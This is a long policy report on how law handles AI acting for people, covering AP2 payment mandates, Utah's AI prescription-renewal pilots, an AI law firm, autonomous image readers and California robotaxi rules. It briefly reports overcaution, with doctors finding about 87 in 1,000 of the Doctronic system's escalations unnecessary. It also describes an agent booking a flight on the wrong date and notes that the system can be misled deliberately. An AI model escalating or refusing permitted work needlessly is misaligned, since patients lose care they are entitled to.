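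A payer's bank generally has to refund an unauthorized payment. In both systems the bank must show that the payer consented, and a record that someone used the right credentials is not necessarily enough. But a payer who was grossly negligent with their credentials can lose the whole amount, and a bank might argue that forwarding every security code to an agent was grossly negligent.

British authorities have acknowledged the problem but not resolved it. On 25 March 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said it would consider "whether change or development of regulation is needed to support agentic AI payments", according to Payment Expert (2026). In July HM Treasury's *Modernising payment services regulation* (2026) asked whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorized payments need updating for AI agents. The consultation closed on 6 October, according to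 Linklaters' *UK to future-proof payment services* (2026).

In the same consultation, the Treasury proposes requiring banks to let a licensed payment company register a customer's mandate for a series of payments, which the company would then initiate. The proposal covers recurring payments in general, but a customer could presumably use such a mandate to give an agent a monthly allowance.

The EU's new Payment Services Regulation will not help soon, because its main refund rules would apply only from late 2028 or early 2029. The Parliament's plenary vote was due on 14 December 2026, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), which also gives the dates for the refund rules. Banks would have to refund unauthorized payments by the end of the next business day unless they have objective grounds to suspect fraud or gross negligence. They would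 also have to refund customers tricked by someone impersonating the bank. Neither rule would cover a customer whose own agent bought the wrong thing.

### A payment mandate, step by step

Payment companies have begun to design schemes that record a user's permission in a form that software can check. One is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses signed documents called mandates. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate shows the companies handling the money what the agent may pay. Each can be "open", stating only limits, or "closed", tied to one purchase.

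A purchase made while the user is absent works as follows:

1. The agent turns the user's request into open mandates. These include the agent's public key, so that nobody else can use them, and preferably expire as soon as the task should be finished.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code without a language model, displays the limits, and the user signs.
3. The agent assembles a purchase. The merchant sends it a signed record of the checkout, which fixes what is for sale and the price.
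4. The agent signs closed mandates for that checkout. They contain a hash, a short code computed from the merchant's record that would change if anyone altered the record.
5. The credential provider, the company that holds the user's payment details, checks the Payment Mandate against the limits. If it passes, the provider gives the agent a payment credential for this purchase. The card network may check the mandate too.
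6. The agent sends the credential and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant. The merchant must check the signatures, compare the hash with the checkout it created and test the purchase against every limit in the Checkout Mandate.
7. The merchant's payment processor checks that the credential covers this checkout. The merchant and the processor then return receipts showing whether they accepted or refused.

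If the user is present, they see and approve the finished purchase directly, so the open mandates are unnecessary. Whether or not the user is present, the checks must run in ordinary code, because the specification treats the agent itself as a potential attacker. An agent may present the same open mandate again only after receiving a rejection, which prevents it from using one permission for several purchases.

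A Payment Mandate can set a budget, an amount range, permitted recipients and payment instruments, a range of execution dates and a maximum number of repeat payments, according to Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*. The user can also restrict the merchants and items at checkout, according to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*. Developers can define new kinds of limit. But the agent drafts the mandates, so a user who signs without reading them closely may approve terms based on a misunderstanding.

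In a dispute, the parties can combine the mandates and receipts to show what the user approved and what each company received. The specification does not cover who wins, how long anyone must keep the documents or how to retrieve them, and it has no automatic way yet to obtain the Checkout Mandate. The proof is weaker in some versions, where a company may rely on a list of agent providers it trusts instead of checking the user's own signature. The record then depends on the provider being truthful. According to PayPal, an earlier version also marks each payment so that the card issuer can see that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

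### A flight on the wrong date

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight from Chicago to Denver on 12 March for at most $200. The agent books a non-refundable seat for 19 March at $185, using a card number the user gave it. The payment itself looks normal because the price is under the limit and the airline sells exactly what the agent ordered.

The best remedy is a US Department of Transportation rule that requires airlines to let customers either cancel without penalty within 24 hours of booking or hold a fare for 24 hours without payment, if the flight is at least seven days away. The rule does not cover online travel agencies. So if the agent booked directly with an airline that allows cancellation, and the user reads the confirmation e-mail that evening, they can cancel and get the whole $185 back.

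After that, the prospects are poor:

| Who might pay | The user's argument | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The airline | The date was a mistake | Nothing, unless the airline had reason to know; the fare's terms may allow a paid change or a credit |
| The bank, for a debit card | The payment was unauthorized | Nothing, because the user gave the agent the card |
| The card issuer, for a credit card | The agent had no authority, or the airline did not deliver as agreed | Probably nothing, because the agent had authority to buy a flight and the airline will provide the one it sold |
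| The agent's maker | The agent ignored the requested date | Possibly up to $185, depending on the maker's terms of service |

The last claim, against the maker, is the fairest because its product caused the loss, but it is also the hardest to pursue for such a small sum. The user would need the chat in which they gave the date, and the maker's terms may limit its liability or require arbitration. A maker could promise to reimburse such mistakes, which for cheap purchases would probably cost less than disputing them.

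If the agent had paid $260, the result with an ordinary card might be much the same. The $200 limit would exist only in the chat, which neither the bank nor the airline could see, and Goodwin's reading of Regulation E covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. A prepaid card loaded with $200 would have stopped the payment.

With AP2, the outcome depends on what the user signed. If the mandate contained only the price limit, every check would succeed, and the signed record would help the airline. A limit on execution dates would not protect the user, because it restricts the day of payment, not the day of the flight. The mandate would have to describe the flight and include the date, 12 March.

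If it did, and the airline accepted the booking anyway, the airline failed to make a check that the specification requires. The user might then have a claim under another part of section 10, which lets a party cancel if it followed an agreed procedure for detecting errors, the other party didn't, and the procedure would have caught the error. The drafters meant this to cover errors by machines as well as people, but nobody seems to have tested it on an AI agent's purchase. If the user was present and approved a screen that showed 19 March, they have little basis for a claim.

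A European or British traveller would have no general right to change their mind, because the 14-day right to cancel online purchases excludes passenger transport. If they had approved the payment with a code, the bank would treat it as authorized. If the agent had paid without one, the bank would have to show that the traveller consented, and their instruction to book a flight would be good evidence of that.

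### How much agents buy

There seems to be no published independent count of what AI agents buy, but the available signs suggest that the market was still small in early 2026. In March, Banco Santander announced what it called the first live end-to-end payment by an AI agent within a regulated banking framework (Dhaliwal, Gatto and Shah, *Agentic AI Use May Trigger Existing Consumer Finance Laws*, 2026). That month, Osborne Clarke's *Agentic Payments* (2026) described the EU's implementations as pilots, with full deployments planned for as early as 2026. The Treasury's consultation refers to a rapid emergence of AI agents in payments but gives no figures.

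Purchases by AI agents are hard to count because an agent that uses its owner's browser and saved card looks like its owner to both the shop and the bank. Official pilots miss some of these purchases, and nobody knows how many. Schemes that label agents' payments would let card issuers count them. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* reports that some online platforms restrict agents, while others allow them and have adjusted how they handle fraud and disputed charges.

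### Documents that need a person

The model law on electronic contracts excludes wills. It also does not cover a health care power of attorney that someone signs alone, because it applies only to dealings between two or more people. State law usually requires the person making a will to sign it before two witnesses. A chatbot can draft the will and an agent can book the witnesses, but the person and the witnesses still have to sign, even in the states that accept electronic wills.

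Notarized documents also require someone to appear before a notary. Section 11 of the model law lets a notary sign electronically, but the drafters expected the notary to be in the room with the signer, confirm their identity and take their oath. Most states now allow the meeting by video. In a house sale, an agent could find a buyer and perhaps even sign the purchase contract, since the law accepts electronic signatures on such contracts. But American land registries generally accept a deed transferring the house only if the seller has acknowledged it before a notary or similar officer. A seller who can't attend may appoint someone else through a power of attorney, but the appointee must be a person or a company, and the power of attorney usually has to be notarized too. House sales in England rarely involve a notary, though an individual who signs a deed needs a witness who is physically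 present.

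## Getting permission for an AI to perform a reserved professional act

A doctor can't lend a medical licence to an AI agent, even if the agent works with the doctor's password. Before software can perform a reserved act itself, such as authorizing a prescription, the authority that controls that act has to agree. Few have done so. Utah has gone furthest, with five clinical pilots under its regulatory mitigation agreements, and it publishes the contracts.

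Under each of these agreements, the state promises a company not to enforce named rules against one product, for one described task and a limited time, but it does not give the software a licence.

### How a company gets an agreement

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 within the state's Department of Commerce. A company in any regulated field may apply to the office if a Utah rule blocks its AI product. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) revised the programme in May 2026. It requires applicants to show that they have the expertise and money to run the test, that the potential benefits to consumers outweigh the risks, that they can monitor those risks, and that the test is suitably small.

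The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes what happens to a clinical proposal:

1. The company tells the office what the product does, who would use it and which rule blocks it. The office makes a first assessment of the clinical risk.
2. Clinicians from outside the office review the evidence and the proposed safeguards.
3. A working group of the state's Medical Licensing Board comments on the proposal. Any other licensing board concerned can comment too.
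4. The company revises its plan, usually several times, to narrow the range of patients and drugs and to specify when the system must escalate a case to a person.
5. The head of the agency that regulates the field signs the agreement together with the office. For medicine this is usually the Division of Professional Licensing, and the office can't act without its signature.
6. The office publishes the agreement, including the full drug list. The company then reports every month, and the office has to audit it.

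Step 3 was added in 2026, after the board complained about the first prescribing pilot. The office now also sends new proposals to outside evaluators, as Stevens reported in October (*Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026).

An agreement lasts at most 12 months, and the office may extend it twice, by 12 months each time. The office may also end an agreement at any time and for any reason, and the company gains no property right that it could defend in court. The state can therefore easily stop a bad pilot, but the company has to build a product that depends on a permission it could suddenly lose.

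The 2026 law added a milder option that doesn't require suspending a rule. In a joint interpretation agreement, the office, the agency and the company settle how an unclear rule applies to a product.

### What the state waives

Doctronic, which runs an AI health assistant and sells video visits with doctors, signed the first of the prescribing agreements in October 2025. Schedule A of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which is the signed version despite its title, sets out what the Division of Professional Licensing will not do:

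- It will not treat the AI system's prescription renewals as unlicensed practice.
- It will not enforce some of the rules on telehealth, such as those on how a provider takes a patient's history, as long as the system follows the procedure in the contract.
- It will not act against a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on these renewals, as long as the clinician relied on the AI system and had no direct contact with the patient.

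In the last of these promises, the division agrees not to enforce some of its licensing standards against a doctor whose only part in a renewal is to supply the name. In its FAQ, the office describes the standards for the responsible professionals as "untouched". They do still exist, but a licence protects patients partly because its holder can lose it, and the state has reduced that threat.

Everything outside Schedule A still applies. Patients can sue, other state bodies can take action, and the laws on privacy, data security and disclosure remain in force. Utah also cannot waive federal law. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the relief covers only administrative enforcement by the state and does not shield anyone from liability or change the professional standard of care. Companies must also carry malpractice insurance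 that covers AI, or insure themselves.

A website's terms of service can still limit a user's right to sue. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reviewed Doctronic's terms in its *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026). They said the company could not be held liable for medical malpractice, denied that any doctor–patient relationship existed, and limited damages to $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and ensuring that the other two clauses did not apply to AI renewals. Its FAQ now lists a ban on broad disclaimers of medical liability as a condition of every pilot.

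Even without such clauses, nobody knows how a claim would turn out. The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that courts have not decided whether the company behind an AI system has the same responsibility, mostly because nobody has asked them to. Doctronic says it has the first malpractice insurance policy for AI.

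### A renewal, step by step

Suppose the patient with no blood-pressure tablets left lives in Utah and takes amlodipine, which is on Doctronic's list. A renewal would go like this:

1. The system discloses that it is an AI and how it will use the patient's data. The patient creates a free account and proves their identity through an outside verification service.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system reads the drug and the dose, and compares the name on the label with the verified identity.
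3. The system looks up the patient in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy and prescription records. If there is a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.
4. The system asks whether the drug is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
5. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it proposes a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it escalates the case to a doctor. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point.
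6. In the pilot's first phase, a licensed physician reviews each proposed renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In later phases it goes there directly. The pharmacist can see that an AI system produced the order and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

The system can't start a treatment or change a dose. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician, in person or by video. The list has about 190 drugs, including asthma inhalers, contraceptives, antidepressants and blood thinners, but no controlled substances or injections.

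Each order carries the name and identification number of a licensed physician. In the later phases, that physician may not have seen the patient or the request. The office still treats the order as the physician's, because physicians set the protocol that the AI system follows.

Under the original contract, physicians were to review renewals for the first 250 patients before they went out, renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and 5–10% of renewals each month from then on. The office has since made it harder to leave the first phase. Each group of medications now needs its own 250 renewals, so uneventful renewals of cholesterol drugs no longer count toward ending advance review of blood thinners. The office must still approve each move to the next phase.

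### The first five months

The state published results in May 2026, and press reports said that doctors agreed with the system in either 91% or 97% of cases. Both figures are correct. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, which quotes the state's data sheet, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed in 91% of cases and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in the rest. A second physician then reviewed those cases and thought most of the renewals could go ahead. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, at least one of the two physicians approved the renewal in 97% of cases.

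The percentages work out like this for every 1,000 requests:

| What the AI system did | What the physicians decided | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (720) | The first physician agreed | 655 |
| | The first wanted more information, but the second approved | 43 |
| | Neither approved | 22 |
| Escalated the case (280) | The physician agreed with the escalation | 193 |
| | The physician found it overly cautious | 87 |

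The 97% figure is more generous because a second physician reviewed only the disagreements. That physician might also have objected to some of the 655 renewals that the first one approved. Across both kinds of decision, the first physician agreed with the system in about 85% of cases.

The important number for the later phases is how many renewals would go out that a doctor would have held back. It is 65 in every 1,000 requests by the first physician's judgement, and 22 if only cases where both physicians objected are counted. Not all of these renewals would have caused harm, since a doctor who wants a recent blood test often renews the drug once the result arrives. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status report from about three months into the pilot, says that Doctronic analysed the disagreements and rated none of them above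 "minor-to-moderate risk".

The doctors who reviewed the cases worked for Doctronic too. Their licences gave them good reason to be careful, but their employer benefits if they agree with its product. They also decided after the system had gathered the information, and people who see a machine's suggestion first tend to follow it, as the radiologists in the mammogram experiment did. The sample was also small. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the licensing board, reports that clinicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. That would be a good result if the independent review the state has started confirms it.

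The state received no reports of serious harm in the first three months, though a doctor was still checking every renewal. A third-party security test found weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misleading the system. The office considered the risk to ordinary users small. It had only anecdotes about benefits, such as patients liking that they could get an answer at night or in their own language.

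Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that doctors have called some escalations overly cautious. This could save a lot of work, because reviewers gain less from checking fewer approvals when many renewals are still escalated. But it could also add to the 22 renewals that neither doctor would have approved. The office is in no hurry to see the change, and described the overcaution in its data sheet as "appropriate and welcome".

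### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. In its letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Its main argument was that each renewal is a clinical decision, in which someone has to consider the dose, side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that assessment, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

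The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the directors of the division and the AI office argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician reviewed every renewal. They added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that the AI system asks about everything the board listed, and that the board's role is advisory. They also reminded the board's members that public bodies in Utah are supposed to reach such recommendations in open meetings.

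The reply is a strong argument against immediate suspension, because as long as a doctor approves each renewal, the system does little more than a good intake form. But the licensing board was mainly worried about software that authorizes renewals itself, which the agreement permits from the second phase. The reply's only answer to this concern is that the state will check the results before moving on. The board might have accepted that more easily if it had been given a say in setting the pass mark.

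In its memorandum two weeks later, the office addressed the clinical argument by considering whether Doctronic should have to obtain the patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but not kidney function, a recent diagnosis, or a note that the patient's doctor wanted to stop the drug. The office answered that many human prescribers don't see this information either. Doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met, and Utah already lets a pharmacist give an emergency supply, normally up to 30 days, based on the pharmacy's own file.

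The memorandum acknowledges weaknesses in this comparison. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them. The pilot also covers chronic disease, where a long record matters most. Even so, the office rejected a strict requirement, partly because an estimated 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care. It recommended that Doctronic offer to retrieve the record or arrange a free video visit, and note why any patient declines both.

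One of its reasons is weak. The office argued that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory tests, but the same document proposed requiring recent test results for certain blood thinners and the blood-pressure drug chlorthalidone, which were on the list. It also proposed that the system ask about bleeding before every renewal of a blood thinner, and that patients on long-term prednisone see a doctor regularly. The state has since removed two drugs from the list, flecainide for irregular heartbeats and butalbital for headaches.

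Medical and consumer groups sided with the board. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) rejects the idea that renewals are an administrative matter safe enough to automate. The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine specialists, urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence. In a commentary that TechTarget describes, Mello warned that once a regulator has accepted an AI system, its maker may be able to change it substantially without facing the same scrutiny again.

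### Whether the pilot continued

The Doctronic agreement ran for 12 months from 24 October 2025. According to the office's FAQ, any continuation after October 2026 needs a decision by the office. If Doctronic applied in time, the law required the office to decide before the agreement expired, but the office doesn't seem to have announced a decision. Reports from early November say the state kept the programme but don't mention an extension.

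The pilot doesn't seem to have left its first phase. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian report from October, reports that a doctor still had to approve every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. Utah announced in January that an AI system could now "legally participate in medical decision-making" (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026), but there is no public evidence that the system has renewed a prescription without a doctor's approval.

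### From renewals to new prescriptions

Legion Health and August AI have similar agreements for renewals. Legion's covers psychiatric medicines such as common antidepressants but excludes benzodiazepines and antipsychotics. Its system has to hand over any patient who shows signs of suicidal thoughts or mania, or who is pregnant. August AI's covers long-term medicines for adults whose condition is stable.

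Nolla Health's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, goes further because its software can start a treatment. The patient photographs their face from five angles and fills in a medical history. The software scores the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels. It can't prescribe pills, and it has to stop or escalate if the patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), the app costs about $5 a month and custom-mixed medicines about $50, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300.

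The review becomes lighter in stages, as it does in the renewal pilots:

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI system may do | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew some psychiatric drugs | Start and renew eight acne treatments |
| Review before the order goes out | 250 renewals in each medication group | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients (original contract) | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
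| Later checks | 5–10% a month | Monthly random samples | At least 10% a month |
| Agreement with physicians required to advance | No figure in the published proposal | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, and no missed exclusions |

The Utah Department of Commerce published Legion's thresholds, including one of 98%. Doctronic's early results were either 91% or 97%, depending on how the state counted agreement. Both figures would fall short of Legion's threshold, and only the higher one would pass Nolla's 95%. An agreement with the state therefore needs to specify who must agree with the system, as well as how often.

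Utah seems to have based Nolla's thresholds more on the harm a mistake could cause than on whether a doctor had already chosen the treatment. Nolla starts treatments with no earlier doctor's decision to rely on, but a wrong acne cream usually causes redness or peeling, while a wrong renewal of a blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed. The office also requires two physicians to review each of the early prescriptions.

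A hundred patients are too few to reliably detect a rare error. Even if the system missed no exclusions in 100 cases, its true miss rate could still be around 3%, and it could be higher among groups such as pregnant patients, who will be few in the sample. The 400 later reviews will help, but a patient may already have the cream by the time their case is reviewed.

Nolla was the first company to meet the licensing board before the state approved the pilot. A physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, says each prescription will carry a clinician's name even though no person writes it. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, objects to AI practising medicine on its own and doubts it could meet the standards that apply to people.

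Expect Fitness, approved at the same time, assigns diagnosis codes to women with pelvic floor problems and drafts exercise plans for them. Physical therapists review the plans at first. More pilots may follow. In its slides for the licensing board, which seem to predate the October agreements, the state asked for help evaluating about 40 new proposals.

### Federal law and the FDA

Utah can suspend its own licensing rules, but federal law still requires a licensed practitioner's order for a prescription drug. The pilots deal with this by putting a physician's name on every order. That works well while the physician reviews each one. Whether it would satisfy federal law if a physician had only approved the protocol is less clear, and no court has decided the point.

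The FDA could also intervene on a different ground, because software that makes recommendations to patients counts as a medical device. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah. This is an enforcement decision, not an authorization, and a later commissioner could reverse it. ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds health research, has a programme to build AI agents that manage cardiovascular disease.

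The Healthy Technology Act would change the federal rule so that AI could count as a practitioner and prescribe a drug without using a doctor's name. A state statute would have to authorize the technology to prescribe that drug, and the FDA would have to have approved, cleared or authorized the technology. Representative David Schweikert, a Republican from Arizona, introduced the current version, H.R. 238, in January 2025.

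The bill is very short and doesn't address liability, insurance or supervision, leaving them to the states and the courts. It went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current Congress ends in January 2027. Schweikert's 2023 version lapsed the same way at the end of an earlier Congress. Even if the bill became law, Utah might need a new statute, because its present one authorizes an office to make temporary contracts and doesn't itself name any technology that may prescribe.

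### Garfield, an AI law firm in England

England has authorized an AI-based provider without suspending any rule. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority announced that it had authorized Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. A client uploads an unpaid invoice, and the system drafts a reminder, then a letter before action, then the claim form and later documents. At launch a reminder cost £2 and a claim form £50.

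The regulator applied the same rules to Garfield as to other firms, and asked how it would check quality, protect client information and avoid conflicts of interest. Garfield's system takes no step without the client's approval. It also doesn't propose case law, which removes the risk of invented precedents. This is a minor limitation because small debt claims rarely depend on precedent. Philip Young, the solicitor who co-founded the firm, planned to check all of the system's output at first and move to samples later.

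Named solicitors remain accountable for everything the system produces. The firm must carry the insurance the regulator requires, which for an incorporated firm is at least £3 million per claim. A client who gets bad work can complain to the Legal Ombudsman or sue. The regulator can discipline the solicitors or withdraw the authorization.

The authorization is still in force and, unlike Doctronic's permission, is permanent, because the firm fits the existing rules. In return, the firm has to keep qualified people who can answer for the work, and its costs will rise with the number of cases if those people have to review many of them.

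### Reading images without a doctor

Regulators allowed software to interpret some medical images without a doctor several years before the Utah pilots. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. Clinic staff photograph the patient's retinas, and the software reports whether the patient should see an eye specialist or repeat the test in a year. The authorization was based on a trial of 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The software correctly identified about 87% of those with more than mild disease and about 90% of those without it.

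The product is still in use, and Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, pays for the test. Holland & Knight reports that Medicare has proposed moving AI analysis of retinal images and other software-based services to a separate payment track in 2027.

In Europe, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained certification in 2022 for ChestLink, which writes reports on chest X-rays. If the software classifies an X-ray as normal with high confidence, it issues the final report. It leaves every other image to a radiologist. Hospitals first run it on old images, then let it draft reports that radiologists check, and only then let it report alone. This order resembles Utah's phases.

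In a Danish study of ChestLink (Plesner and colleagues, 2023), the software would have wrongly passed only ten of 1,100 abnormal X-rays as normal. But it would have cleared only 28% of the normal ones, or about 8% of all the images, because most patients in these hospitals had something wrong. It could save more work in a screening service for healthy people, where more of the images would be normal.

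British rules on medical radiation expect a trained person to evaluate each X-ray, so a hospital there can't simply copy this. Those rules don't apply to photographs of skin, which involve no radiation. Software called DERM checks magnified photographs of suspicious moles and can rule out cancer in some patients without a dermatologist looking at the pictures. In 2025 NICE, which advises the National Health Service, accepted its use for three years while hospitals collect more evidence.

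### Who answers under each route

| Route | Status | Who gives permission | Who would probably answer for harm | Does a human licence still stand behind the act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah renewals (Doctronic) | A doctor still approved every renewal in October 2026 | The AI office and the licensing division | The company and the named physician, though no court has tested this | Yes, by name, but the division won't act against a physician merely for being named |
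| Utah first prescriptions (Nolla) | Running since October 2026 | The same | The same | Yes, by name |
| Healthy Technology Act | A bill in committee | A state statute and the FDA | Not specified | No |
| Garfield | Authorized since 2025 | The Solicitors Regulation Authority | The firm, its insurer and its named solicitors | Yes |
| LumineticsCore | Authorized since 2018 | The FDA | The maker for a wrong reading, the clinic for bad photographs or missed follow-up | Not behind the reading, though a clinician treats the patient |
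| ChestLink | Certified in the EU since 2022 | A certification body under EU device law | The maker, and possibly the hospital that chose to rely on it | Not behind the reports it issues alone |

Regulators have let the image readers do reserved work without a licensed person checking each result, for narrow questions that regulators could test in advance against a known answer. A renewal is harder to test this way because it depends on what the patient mentions and what has happened since the last appointment, and two doctors may reasonably disagree. Garfield avoids the problem by keeping solicitors responsible and excluding legal research, the riskiest task, from the system.

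Utah's later phases would fall in between. The named physician would be responsible for thousands of orders without having read most of them, so a patient would know whom to sue but could not infer from the name that anyone had considered their case. That may be acceptable if the company is well insured and the state really audits it. It is weaker than Garfield's arrangement, though, because the physician's own licence is less at risk.

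The state's slides for the board list four models it is considering to replace the temporary agreements: AI that works under a physician's supervision, a physician-like licence, a framework based on clinical trials, and oversight of an AI system from development through later updates. Under the licence model, the FDA would evaluate the system's training and the state would monitor a "digital residency" before the system could practise. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, has also argued for licensing clinical AI. His reason is that medicine standardized doctors' training to protect patients from unproven doctors. A licensed AI would still need a company or person behind it who can pay damages.

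Whichever model Utah chooses will apply only in Utah. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* raises the question of how a pharmacy in another state should treat an AI-generated renewal when that state has no rule on the subject. A Utah patient traveling there might have a valid order for amlodipine, with a physician's name on it, and the pharmacist might still be unsure whether to fill it.

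## Giving AI physical access

An AI system has no body, so it can affect physical things only by controlling a machine or by telling a person what to do, as when a man placed AlphaGo's stones on the board. A machine often needs a permit, particularly if it moves around among the public. A person following an AI system's instructions can go wherever people are allowed, and the system usually needs no permit.

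### Driverless cars in California

A company that wants to carry paying passengers in driverless cars in California needs permission from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the car may use public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates companies that transport people for money, decides whether it may carry passengers. The CPUC requires the DMV permit before it will issue its own.

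The California DMV rewrote its autonomous vehicle rules in April 2026. According to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test its cars with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to offer a commercial service. It must complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, and submit a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, the software and the company's operations are safe. The people who assist the cars remotely must meet licensing and training standards. The company must respond to calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds and, when local officials order it, direct its cars out of an emergency area within two minutes.

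The mileage is the easiest of these requirements for a large company to meet. A hundred cars that each drive 100 miles a day would finish 50,000 miles in five days. That distance is too short to show much about fatal crashes, because US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven. The DMV therefore has to rely mostly on the safety case and on what it learns after the cars are in service.

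The CPUC is concerned with passengers. Smart Cities Dive reports that a company needs the same kind of carrier permit as other charter transport firms and a plan for keeping passengers safe without a driver, and must file quarterly reports. The commission also has its own stages. According to the CPUC, the first pilot programme requires a safety driver in the car, and companies may collect fares only in the later "deployment" programmes, one with a safety driver and one without.

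### How long Waymo took

In October 2018, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, received a DMV permit to test cars without a driver, about six months after the state began offering such permits. The table shows what followed. The dates of the first three steps come from CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*.

| Date | What Waymo could newly do | Time since the previous step |
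|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2022 | Charge fares with a safety driver in the car | |
| 18 November 2022 | Carry passengers without a driver, free of charge | 9 months |
| 10 August 2023 | Charge fares without a driver in San Francisco | 9 months |
| 1 March 2024 | Extend the service to Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula | 7 months |
| November 2025 | Carry passengers on freeways | 20 months |

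Almost five years passed between Waymo's driverless testing permit and its first driverless fare. The expansion to Los Angeles was quicker, because the DMV had already approved the new area and the CPUC only had to accept an updated safety plan. Waymo applied on 19 January 2024, and CPUC staff approved the request six weeks later. The Los Angeles transport department, San Mateo County, the city of South San Francisco, San Francisco's transport authority and a taxi workers' group had all protested, while 81 responses supported the company, according to CPUC (2024).

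The CPUC's 2022 authorization already covered roads with speed limits of up to 65 miles per hour, so Waymo's own caution probably caused much of its delay in opening freeways to passengers.

Waymo has more than 1,000 robotaxis in Los Angeles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), up from about 100 when it opened to everyone there. A recall in June 2026 covered nearly 3,900 of its cars nationwide, a useful measure of fleet size because manufacturers must tell the federal safety regulator how many vehicles a recall affects.

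### Who answers when there is no driver

Police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo in 2025 after it made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They could not write a ticket because California traffic tickets went on an individual's driving licence, and the car had no driver.

Since 1 July 2026, an officer can instead send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington (2026), and the DMV reviews the incident. A DMV spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the manufacturer is "the entity responsible for correcting the behavior" (*Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*, 2026). If the manufacturer can't fix the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, Jacobs reports in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*.

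The company's responsibility differs from a driver's because every car in its fleet runs similar software, so one fault may affect thousands of cars and one correction may fix them all. But nobody at the company has a personal licence at stake, as a driver does, or a solicitor who signs for AI's work. State Senator Dave Cortese wants more attention to the people who help the cars remotely. "If you don't have a driver in the car, where is the nearest human?" he asked in CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. A remote operator, like a partner reviewing drafts, can check only so much, and Cortese has introduced a bill to limit how many cars each operator may monitor.

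Victims can sue the company. Under the California Code of Regulations, the testing rules in force before April 2026 required a manufacturer to show that it could pay $5 million in damages through insurance, a bond or its own funds.

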